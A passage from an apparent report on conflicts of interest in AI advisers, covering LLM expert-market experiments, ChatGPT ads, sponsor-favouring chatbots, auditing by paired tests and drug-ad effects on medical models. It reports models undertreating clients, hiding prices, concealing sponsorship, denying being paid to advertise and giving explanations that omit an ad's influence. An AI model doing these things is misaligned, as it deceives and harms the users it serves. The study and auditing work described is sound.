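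Experts earned the most when the model was selfish and clients did not know it. Unless a rule forces disclosure, those who profit from a selfish model have a strong incentive to keep it secret. With verifiability, however, experts earned more from a visible objective they had chosen themselves (1.5) than from a hidden selfish one (0.9). Under liability, efficiency was high in every version, and disclosure did not significantly affect it.

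### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

A single round among strangers is a harsh test, and many real advisers see the same client again. Erlei and Meub therefore had GPT-5.1 play both experts and clients for 16 rounds, with 15 simulated markets per condition. They left liability out of the 16-round markets because it had already brought every client into the market in single rounds.

Repeated rounds brought clients into the market but did not make the experts honest. With selfish experts and no rule, almost no clients entered in the first round. Competition then drove prices down, and from the fourth round on almost all clients entered. The selfish experts undertreated nearly every client with a big problem throughout. Experts with no stated aim were nearly as bad, though they undertreated 87% of the time instead of almost 100% when clients could recognise individual experts. Being recognisable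 did not change how the selfish experts behaved.

The clients caused part of the problem. They looked at the price and ignored the markups, and they returned to experts who had cheated them once the price was low enough. In single rounds under verifiability, all of them approached experts who posted 4 and 7, prices that reward undertreatment, and none approached the selfish experts who posted 5 and 9. Those selfish experts would have cheated them too, but the clients could not have known that from the prices. The Claude clients had made the opposite mistake, turning down every offer that was not backed by liability, including honest ones.

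The clients' preference for low prices also concentrated the market. An expert with any clients typically had about three of the four, compared with one or two among the students. If many people use the same model to find an adviser, a small difference in price could give one supplier most of the business, whether or not that supplier is honest.

The income figures are harder to interpret. With selfish experts, the four clients made a total of $160 over the 16 rounds when they could not recognise the experts and $55 when they could. They would have made about $102 by not trading. The arithmetic suggests that luck, rather than reputation, explains the lower income. If experts undertreat everyone, the market's total income depends only on how many clients trade and how many of those happen to have small problems. More clients traded when they could recognise the experts, yet the market's total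 was lower. The published trade rates and profits imply that about 69% of the clients who traded had a small problem when they could not recognise the experts, compared with about 47% when they could. With experts who had no stated aim, clients made more when they could recognise them ($184 against $103), and luck probably contributed to that difference too.

The same caution applies to Erlei and Meub's finding that verifiability often lowered total income. The undertreatment rates are better evidence because they do not depend on how many clients drew a big problem. Under verifiability with competition, the students undertreated 53% of the time, or 36% if clients could recognise them. GPT-5.1, when given a selfish aim or no aim, undertreated at least 97% of the time either way.

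The aim given in the prompt did change the experts' behaviour. Models told to be fair or to maximise the combined payoff rarely undertreated anyone. But with no rule, the experts that maximised the combined payoff set prices so low that they lost about $60 over the 16 rounds, while their clients made $405. A company could not run its assistant that way for long unless somebody else covered the losses.

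### What a credible disclosure would need

Of the remedies in these experiments, a visible objective looks the most promising for AI advisers, because no human expert can offer one. But the experimenter set up conditions that nobody provides in a real market. Clients could trust that the objective on the screen was the one in the prompt. The experts had chosen it without knowing that clients might see it, so they had no reason to pick a generous one to impress them. The clients had also passed a test of their understanding of the game. In the surveys for the purely human market, about 60% of recruits did not get through the comprehension questions.

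Once experts know that clients reward a generous objective, all of them will want to advertise one. Fine words cost little, as the Practice Fusion and Schwab cases showed. An operator could easily publish one system prompt and run another, or publish the true one and rewrite it the following week. At a minimum, someone independent would have to compare the published prompt with the one in use, without warning and more than once. A buried commission might also sit somewhere other than the prompt, such as in the list of products that the model is allowed to recommend. (The next section looks at sponsored recommendations.)

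Clients may learn less than they think from knowing an assistant's true objective. When Claude played both sides under liability, the models that maximised the combined payoff overcharged in 92% of cases. This followed their instructions, because overcharging moves money from the client to the expert without changing the total. The same objective can also lead to different behaviour under different market rules. Models with a fairness objective charged the honest price 98% of the time under liability, but under verifiability they undertreated about half of the clients with big problems. Clients would learn more from a promise about conduct, such as that the assistant will never recommend a more expensive product when a cheaper one meets the stated need.

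A promise about conduct also has the advantage that outsiders can test it. They can send in clients whose needs they already know and count how often the model gets it wrong, as these experiments did. Reading the prompt cannot replace such a test, because a reader would not have predicted the undertreatment at equal markups or the more expensive flights that some models recommended to wealthier users under a neutral prompt.

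A promise would carry more weight if breaking it cost money. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online marketplace with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as both buyer and seller. Sellers could pass off poor goods as good ones, and when ratings were the only check on them, they did so in an average of 46 sales per run. The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, which went to the buyer if a challenge proved the claim false. Misdescribed sales fell to an average of 14 per run, and both buyers and sellers made more money.

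The payoffs in that experiment show why this would be harder to do for advice. A seller made 4 on an honest sale of good quality and 6 by passing off poor quality, and the deposit was 8. Lying becomes unprofitable once buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of the lies, because a one-in-four risk of losing 8 cancels the extra 2. Buyers in the simulation discovered the true quality after every purchase, so that rate was easy to reach. If they had discovered only one lie in twenty, the deposit would have had to be more than 40. Bauer (2026), who heads a compliance consultancy, applies similar reasoning to promises of compensation in the theoretical paper *Three Ceilings*, and concludes that if clients can prove only half of the failures, the promise must be worth at least twice the loss.

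Liability runs into the same difficulty. It was the most dependable remedy for undertreatment in all of these markets, with human and artificial experts alike, but there the software enforced it by removing the option to undertreat. No court can do that. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court may be unable to establish whether a treatment worked (how does a patient prove that the pain is still there?) and that the outcome often depends on what the client did as well. Real experts also make honest mistakes in diagnosis, which the game rules out. If they are liable for every problem they miss, they have a reason to overtreat, and an assistant's operator could protect itself by having the model send everyone with a cough to hospital. (What the law currently requires of operators is a matter for a later section.)

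Clients in the game also have the advantage of always learning at the end of a round how much they made, so they know when an expert has left their problem unsolved. The man with asthma who stays at home and recovers receives no such figure. A deposit or a liability rule would work best for claims that somebody can check without knowing the client's outcome. A travel site could stake money on the claim that its assistant recommends the same flights to rich and poor customers who make the same request, because anyone with two test accounts could show if the claim were false.

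## Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to some users in the United States. In August the company reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI gains when people see and click on ads, so users may reasonably wonder whether the ads affect the answers.

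According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults may see ads on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day and give up some tools, such as image generation. Ads appear in a labelled box below the answer, and OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

The system that picks the ads uses the conversation's topic, the advertisers' bids and, if personalisation is on, signals from past chats. Advertisers can describe the kind of conversation they want their ads to appear in. They pay per view or per click, and OpenAI's page for advertisers, also called *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI says it tells advertisers how many people saw or clicked on an ad but never shows them anyone's conversations.

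OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads run on separate systems from the chat model, it explains, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the responses. The launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adds that answers are optimised for what is most helpful to the user. (Anthropic has said it will keep its own assistant, Claude, free of ads, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records.)

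### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can see where the ads appear and whether they are labelled. Emma Lurie and three colleagues checked this in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026). They simulated 91 users with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from the answers. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues write in *Ads for Agents* (2026) that they know of no other audit of ads in a chatbot that the public uses.

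Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. Three of the researchers discuss this pattern in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of household income, so an account with $50,000 more income than another would have less than half the odds. The study cannot show why. Advertisers may have targeted poorer users, or the simulated users at different income levels may have talked about different things.

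Outsiders can also check which topics attract ads, though the rules keep changing. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health. It now lets some health and finance companies advertise but keeps ads away from "personal health conversations". Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four rule changes between March and August. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by a search-marketing company, found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts. OpenAI may not have broken its own rule, because a question about the price of a dental plan is hardly a personal health conversation, but that depends on which conversations OpenAI counts as personal.

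The claim about influence is much harder to test. SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of placements ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser as a source for its answer. This figure means little unless we know how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had paid nothing. An answer can also favour a company without citing its website.

If OpenAI wanted to favour its advertisers, it could train the preference into the model without leaving an instruction for anyone to find. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot rule this out without access to the training data and methods.

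Even if advertisers have no say in ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI promises, a model that tended to turn conversations towards shopping could earn OpenAI more money, because the topic of a conversation helps determine which ads appear. There is no evidence that ChatGPT does this, and OpenAI says it puts user trust ahead of revenue and does not optimise for time spent. But outsiders cannot inspect the reward signal to confirm these claims.

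Asking ChatGPT about its ads does not help either. It gave a reporter a wrong answer in the first week of the ad test, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. By default, the model cannot see the ads that appear under its answers.

### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when advertising is mixed into their answers. They had 23 models play a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested favouring sponsors, and ran each condition 100 times. The scenarios covered seven kinds of conflict between the user's interests and the company's. In one, the assistant could recommend a sponsored flight or an equally suitable one at little more than half the price. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83% of trials.

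Another scenario tested whether the assistant would interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so in 94% of trials according to the paper's abstract, or 88% according to its introduction. Qwen 3 Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, hid prices that made the sponsor look bad in 24% of trials (29% in the introduction). These figures come from the paper's first version, from April 2026, and the researchers revised some of them in August. Some models also concealed that a recommendation was sponsored. The researchers also tested whether models would recommend a sponsor's harmful loans. Most of the models put the company ahead of the user in several of these situations.

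Hiding prices is worse than mentioning sponsored products first. A travel site that mentions its partners first is doing roughly what a supermarket does when it puts a brand at eye level, and a customer who can see both prices can still choose the cheaper flight. If the assistant hides the price, the customer loses that choice and has to rely on the assistant's judgement.

The models' behaviour also varied strongly with how wealthy the user seemed and how much the model reasoned before answering. A business that tested its assistant with only one type of customer could therefore miss a bias that affects others.

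These experiments did not test the ads in ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the system prompt, and OpenAI says that its advertisers have no such access to the chat model. GPT-5.1's result shows what a travel site could get from that model by putting a suggestion in the prompt, but it is not evidence of whether OpenAI has made such a suggestion. Results could differ considerably between models, so a business that wants a loyal assistant should test the model it plans to license with the prompt it plans to use.

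Users can partly defend themselves by asking for a table of the options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated some of the experiments on twelve models and added a user request of this kind, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long. The request removed the sponsor's advantage on every model, except in the scenario where the sponsored product was itself harmful. A table is little help there because the user should not buy any of the options. In these tests the request only had to counteract an instruction in the prompt, and it might be less effective against a preference that came from training.

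### Whether people notice

Wu and colleagues measured what the models did but did not test whether anyone would notice. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that included advertising in its answers and gave it to people who did not know about the ads. When someone asked for help making a personal website, for example, the chatbot could put a link to LinkedIn in the code as a placeholder.

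The 179 participants worked in six groups of about 30, one for each combination of model (GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5) and advertising (none, undisclosed or disclosed). Participants who got ads from GPT-4o rated it as more helpful than those who used it without ads. They also viewed the advertised products most favourably when the ads were undisclosed. GPT-3.5 promoted products more clumsily, and one participant complained that it "was more of a salesperson".

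Only 51.7% of participants noticed the disclosure, which matches 30 of the 58 people in the two groups that had one. With so few people, the true figure could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. Only two people clicked on the disclosure to learn more. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

The groups were small and the advertised products were mostly familiar brands, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. Still, the higher ratings are a warning for any company that uses customer satisfaction to check whether its assistant serves customers well, because the chatbot with hidden ads would have passed that check.

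### Paired testing

Researchers can detect a sponsor's influence without relying on anyone to notice it. In a paired test, they ask the same question many times, change only who profits from the answer, and compare the results.

Suppose a travel site's assistant recommends Airline A to a user who thinks the assistant is equally likely to be neutral or biased. A neutral assistant would pick A half the time, and a biased one would pick it 83% of the time, as Grok did with its sponsor. The recommendation should raise the user's estimate of the probability of bias from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.50), or about 62%. A single recommendation is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a real user would not know either rate.

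Repeating the question reduces the effect of chance. If an assistant recommends A with probability *p*, the share of A's in *n* independent trials typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For a rate of 50% and 100 trials, this is 5 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, the observed share will be within about 10 points of the true rate, or twice the standard error. With ten trials, the margin would be 31 points.

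Even a precise rate does not show why the assistant recommends A. It might recommend A 83% of the time because A has better flights. To find out, the tester runs 100 trials with A as the sponsor and 100 with B as the sponsor, keeping the flights, prices and wording identical. If A's share falls from 83% to 40%, the quality of its flights cannot explain the change.

Both rates are uncertain, so the margin of error for the difference between them is larger, at about 14 points. Such a test could easily miss a small bias. If an assistant had millions of users, an airline might pay well to raise its rate from 50% to 55%, and no single customer would detect the change. A tester would need nearly 1,600 trials in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, but a business could run that many automatically on its own assistant.

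The method is older than chatbots. Pouryousef and colleagues describe AdFisher, a tool that ran controlled experiments with simulated web users and found that female profiles saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. They also describe a study of Google search that paired each test account with an identical one. Identical accounts can get different results by chance, so the researchers counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation, which they found in 11.7% of results.

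### Testing a product from outside

Wu and colleagues wrote the system prompt, so they could switch the sponsorship on and off. Someone testing ChatGPT from outside cannot do that, but could compare free accounts that show ads with free accounts that have turned them off. This comparison would detect only an influence that depended on the account's settings. If OpenAI had trained the model to favour advertisers, both groups of accounts would get the same biased answers.

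A tester could also wait for a big advertiser to start or stop paying, and compare how often ChatGPT recommends it before and after. Booking.com would be an obvious company to watch, since SE Ranking found that it accounted for 62.57% of the travel ads it collected. The tester would also need to follow rivals whose spending had not changed, because OpenAI might update the model in the meantime. Even then, the advertiser might have changed its prices or website in the same month, which could justify recommending it more or less often.

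Personalisation makes test accounts less representative. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers and show ads to the matching ChatGPT users, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели*, which reports an investigation by the technology site 404 Media. A new test account is on no such list and has no past chats, so it may receive different ads from a real customer's account. If answers also depend on a user's history, it may receive different answers too.

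Access is also a practical problem. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) planned 1,120 test accounts but could deploy only 826, because the others failed verification when they were created. Many researchers avoid this problem by sending questions straight to the model through a developer's connection. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most work on AI shopping advice has used this method, with questions the researchers wrote themselves. But the product that customers use may add its own system prompt, search results and memory, any of which could introduce or remove a bias.

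A test result can also go out of date without warning when the operator changes the prompt or the model, so a business that relies on the test should repeat it after every known update and at random times in between.

Comparing only the final recommendations would miss steering that happens through the assistant's questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mostly about features on which the sponsor's product does well. If a hotel-booking assistant asks about the pool but never about noise, the customer may truthfully say that a pool would be nice. The program that makes the recommendation can then follow the stated preferences, without any information about the sponsor, and still pick the wrong hotel. To catch this, a tester has to decide in advance what a simulated customer cares about, let the assistant conduct the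 whole conversation, and check whether the final choice suits that customer.

### Does disclosure help?

Experiments with human advisers suggest that the obvious remedy, telling users who is paying, can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who got a better look at the jar gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

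The advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew that their adviser gained from high estimates. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with less money and their advisers with more. The advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

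*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found another drawback of disclosure. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. *Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sah and Loewenstein, found an important benefit. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, many avoided it if they would have had to disclose it.

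The last result fits the market experiments with Claude, where disclosure worked best when clients had a better expert to turn to. A label on a chatbot's recommendation probably helps most when users can easily switch to an assistant with no sponsor. It helps much less if they have to work out how much to discount a particular recommendation, which even the volunteers with the coins could not do.

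None of these experiments with coins or advisers involved a language model, so the results may not transfer to chatbots. People usually read a chatbot's advice in private, so they may feel less pressure to accept it. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants told the chatbot to remove the advertising, as in "Remove the portion about Nike, please." Nobody knows whether a model would exaggerate more after a disclosure, but an operator that had disclosed the sponsorship might write a prompt that promotes the sponsor harder. A paired test could check both possibilities by keeping the sponsor the same and changing only the disclosure.

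Disclosure is more complicated when the assistant itself does the shopping. Many AI agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside tools such as a shop's product search. The owner of a tool can include paid items in its results, and the user sees those items, and any label marking them as sponsored, only if the model passes them on. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in more than 100,000 public MCP servers in November 2026. Only 0.57% of the servers showed evidence of advertising, but of the 6,499 ads examined, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination.

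Tool owners have a reason to leave out the "sponsored" label. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked as sponsored, though the effect was weaker when the system prompt said the agent worked for a booking platform. Agents may therefore avoid sponsored items more readily than people do, but only if the items are labelled and the operator has not told the agent to work for someone other than the user.

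Under one proposal, every paid item would carry a standard tag naming the advertiser, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's software could then display the tag even if the model left it out of its answer. Tool owners would still have to declare their ads honestly, but auditors could catch some who didn't by looking for commission codes in the links.

OpenAI may soon face the same problem in its own products. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that dots suggests things to buy without being asked and can pay for them, and that a spokesperson did not rule out advertising there. OpenAI's current safeguard is to keep the ad in a box below the answer, where the user can ignore it. If an assistant makes the purchase itself, the user may never see such a box.

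## Medical assistants for doctors and patients

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for doctors that gets most of its revenue from advertising, much of it by makers of drugs and medical devices. A doctor can ask it which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys and get an answer with references within seconds. About 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million patient encounters, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, which relays an NBC News report. The count comes from the company, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

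By the autumn, doctors were asking OpenEvidence more than 42 million questions a month. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, adds that the company expects $400 million to $500 million from advertisers this year. Even if doctors had asked 42 million questions in every month of 2026, that would be roughly 80 cents to a dollar per question. Advertisers pay that much because doctors write prescriptions.

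If any users can check an assistant's advice for themselves, doctors should be able to.

### How OpenEvidence answers, and what it promises about ads

When a doctor asks a question, the software searches a collection of medical literature and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The collection includes the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA journals, Cochrane's reviews of medical research and a leading set of American cancer guidelines, according to *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* by Nobes, Sanders and colleagues.

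On its advertising page, OpenEvidence promises an "impenetrable separation" between ads and answers. It says the two run on unconnected systems, advertisers can never influence the content, and ads are clearly marked. The formal policy on the same page, dated August 2024, permits contextual advertising, which matches an ad to what the reader is looking at, and native advertising, which resembles the material around it. The company can change the policy at any time by posting a new one.

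Contextual ads don't contradict the promise, because a question can determine the ad without the ad affecting the answer. But they do let a company promote its blood thinner beside an answer about blood thinners. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* cites medical journal editors' recommendations against selling ads meant to appear next to editorial content on the same product, and says some AI tools for doctors now sell ads this way. EBSCO sells a competing reference tool by subscription, so it has an interest in making the point.

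Singh and Mello discuss the same business model in a June 2026 JAMA Viewpoint and accept that advertising gives clinicians access when their employers don't pay for a subscription. According to Populer's summary, they want clear labels on ads, separation of ads from clinical answers, strict limits on targeting ads by the doctor's query, and continuing oversight by health systems and professional bodies. A doctor can see whether an ad is labelled but, like ChatGPT's users, has to take the company's word that ads are kept separate from the answers.

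### What a citation lets a doctor check

Citations are the main way OpenEvidence lets a doctor check an answer, and they appear to be real. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies published up to January 2026, reports that the assistant avoided invented references, a common fault of earlier chatbots. It also reports errors of interpretation in answers whose citations were accurate. A doctor can catch these errors by comparing the answer with the cited paper.

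Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they opened the links in AI answers only when an answer surprised them, according to Gizmodo. But in a survey of 3,379 US doctors by Doximity, a rival company, about two-thirds said they regularly verify medical information from AI themselves, according to Inc. Russia. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and a few interviews aren't a representative sample, so it's uncertain how many doctors regularly check.

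In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades each paper cited in an answer from A to D. An A stands for rigorous systematic reviews, while a D may mean that the evidence comes from animals (TechTarget, *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*). The grades help doctors who would otherwise treat every cited paper as equally reliable.

But the links and grades don't cover papers that the answer leaves out. Suppose two drugs work equally well for a condition, rigorous reviews support both, and an answer recommends one and cites its review. The citation is real, the summary is accurate and the paper earns an A, so a doctor who opens the link will find nothing wrong. She would have to search the literature herself to learn about the other drug's review, which is the work she wanted the assistant to do.

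An assistant can leave out relevant papers for reasons unrelated to advertising. Nobes and colleagues ask how a tool without access to every journal can represent all the evidence, and whether its preference for guidelines and large trials leads it to omit studies of how drugs perform in ordinary practice. They write for Open Pharma, which promotes access to research sponsored by drug companies and so has a stake in what the assistant includes.

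### What a drug advertisement does to a model

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether an advertisement can change which drug a model recommends. Early results circulated in the spring, and The Lancet Digital Health published the study in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the design. The researchers gave 33 cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models sometimes saw only the case and sometimes saw a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as one, immediately before it. Everything else stayed the same, so this was a paired test of the kind described for the flight assistants.

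In the main experiment reported in HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026), models had to pick one of four named drugs. They chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time when shown an ad for it, and 35.0% of the time without the ad. The ads described the product and did not ask the model to recommend it. In four combinations of model and case, the model never chose the drug without the ad and always chose it with the ad. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

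If the ads rarely stopped a model from recommending a drug, they caused about a quarter of the recommendations for advertised drugs (12.6 of every 47.6). Someone who reads a single answer can't tell whether the ad caused the recommendation.

The ad's effect varied widely between models. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a summary by the Swiss physician Jean Gabriel Jeannot, reports that the ad raised the advertised drug's share by more than 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test. In an earlier version of the study, the averages were 29.8 points for Google, 10.9 for OpenAI and about 2 for Anthropic, according to Inc. Russia. So language models don't have to be this easy to influence, and a hospital choosing between suppliers has reason to ask how their models perform on such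 a test. The study tested the versions available in February 2026, and later ones may do better or worse.

The written explanations seldom revealed the ad's influence. Models mentioned the ad in 29.9% of free-text answers, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers. The models' stated confidence did not change.

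Ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The researchers did not test OpenEvidence or any other specialised tool, and they put the ad into the model's input, which OpenEvidence and OpenAI say they never do. Their result therefore shows what could happen if promotional text reached the model, perhaps inside a web page the assistant had looked up, but it is not evidence that any company allows this. Advertisers in ChatGPT may not claim to treat a condition, though hospitals can now advertise there, as AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT* reports.

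### Why a doctor would miss it

Doctors look for mistakes, and choosing the advertised drug from several suitable ones isn't a mistake. The doctor correctly judges from her training that the recommended drug is reasonable, and it is consistent with the guidelines. If she opens links only when an answer surprises her, she won't open the ones in this answer. The patient's progress won't alert her either, since another suitable drug might have worked just as well.

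A bias towards a bad drug is easier to catch than a bias between equivalent drugs. Some doctors would know the advice was wrong, and some patients would eventually do worse. Ordinary evaluations would also detect it, because they score answers against a standard. When the drugs are equivalent, the advertised choice and the neutral one both get full marks, so an assistant could get the top score on every accuracy test while recommending one manufacturer's drug in most of these cases.

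Such a bias can do harm, because two drugs can be equally acceptable under a guideline and still differ in price, side effects or how often the patient has to take them. In the economists' terms, recommending an advertised drug that costs more is closest to overtreatment.

An assistant's recommendations can greatly increase spending on medicines even when it shows no advertisements. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* by Daiju Ueda's team, in which five leading models strongly favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, following the models' choices substantially raised spending on medicines. The preference correlated with a brand's fame and online visibility, so it probably came from text that the models learned from or looked up, which would not require a drug company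 to pay the assistant's operator.

### Rival tests of accuracy

The evidence conflicts even on OpenEvidence's accuracy. In a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested three general models against two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and 500 clinical scenarios (HealthBench).

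| Assistant | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by just three questions out of 500. The gaps on the clinical scenarios were much wider, although OpenAI created that test and its own model came first. Twelve clinicians also judged answers to 100 real queries without knowing which assistant had written them. The general models again did better than the specialised tools, which did about as well as the summary Google shows above its search results.

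OpenEvidence responded on LinkedIn by accusing the researchers of an "obvious" conflict of interest and of ignoring data contamination, and called the benchmarks unfit for judging tools of its kind. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that it also accused them of bias. Contamination means a model has seen the test questions in training, so a high score partly reflects memory. This is a fair worry about the exam questions, which have been public for years. It is a weaker objection to the 100 real queries, which came from NYU Langone's private version of GPT, according to Darwin Research. A different problem with those queries is that doctors had chosen to put them to a general chatbot, and may ask OpenEvidence other kinds of question.

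Despite its earlier low opinion of benchmarks, OpenEvidence announced new models later in the year by reporting that one had answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. The company added that such tests leave out the doctor who uses the tool.

A second comparison found the opposite. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each physician saw two unlabelled answers to a question from their own specialty and said which was better. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest a tie. Averaged over all three rivals, OpenEvidence's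 wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1 points. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, under a plan agreed with the researchers. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred it, by a smaller margin. Physicians also preferred it on a set of HealthBench questions, although it had scored far behind on HealthBench questions in the other study. That study tested earlier versions and scored answers against written criteria, whereas this one asked physicians which of two answers they preferred.

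Physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison. All four assistants won on accuracy more often than they lost when their answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. The longer answers may have been more accurate, or the physicians may have mistaken detail for accuracy, especially in so little time.

In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad called the first comparison already obsolete when it was published, because its last tests dated from February. His criticism is reasonable, given how quickly these products change. A hospital would do better to repeat a small test of its own than to rely on either ranking.

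OpenEvidence prefers to cite evidence of which tools physicians choose. In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) pointed to an experiment in which physicians could use any tool they liked. They consulted OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots together for 19.8%. The company argued that a physician can tell within a handful of queries whether an AI is good enough. Physicians probably can judge convenience and spot obvious blunders that quickly, but a tool's popularity among them is weak evidence of qualities they cannot observe. For example, the doctors who used Practice Fusion's records software did not notice that a drug company had designed one of its alerts.

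None of these comparisons tested whether answers favour advertisers.

### Patients

Patients know less than doctors and get less help from citations. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues measured how well 300 people without medical training judged answers to health questions (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, NEJM AI, 2025). Doctors on an online platform wrote some of the answers. A language model wrote the others, which physicians had rated as high or low in accuracy.

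Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They considered the accurate AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about as good as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice, including advice that could harm them or send them to a doctor unnecessarily. The study used an early model. Newer assistants make fewer such errors, but the remaining errors are no easier to spot.

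The two headache patients in the opening section come from a larger study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

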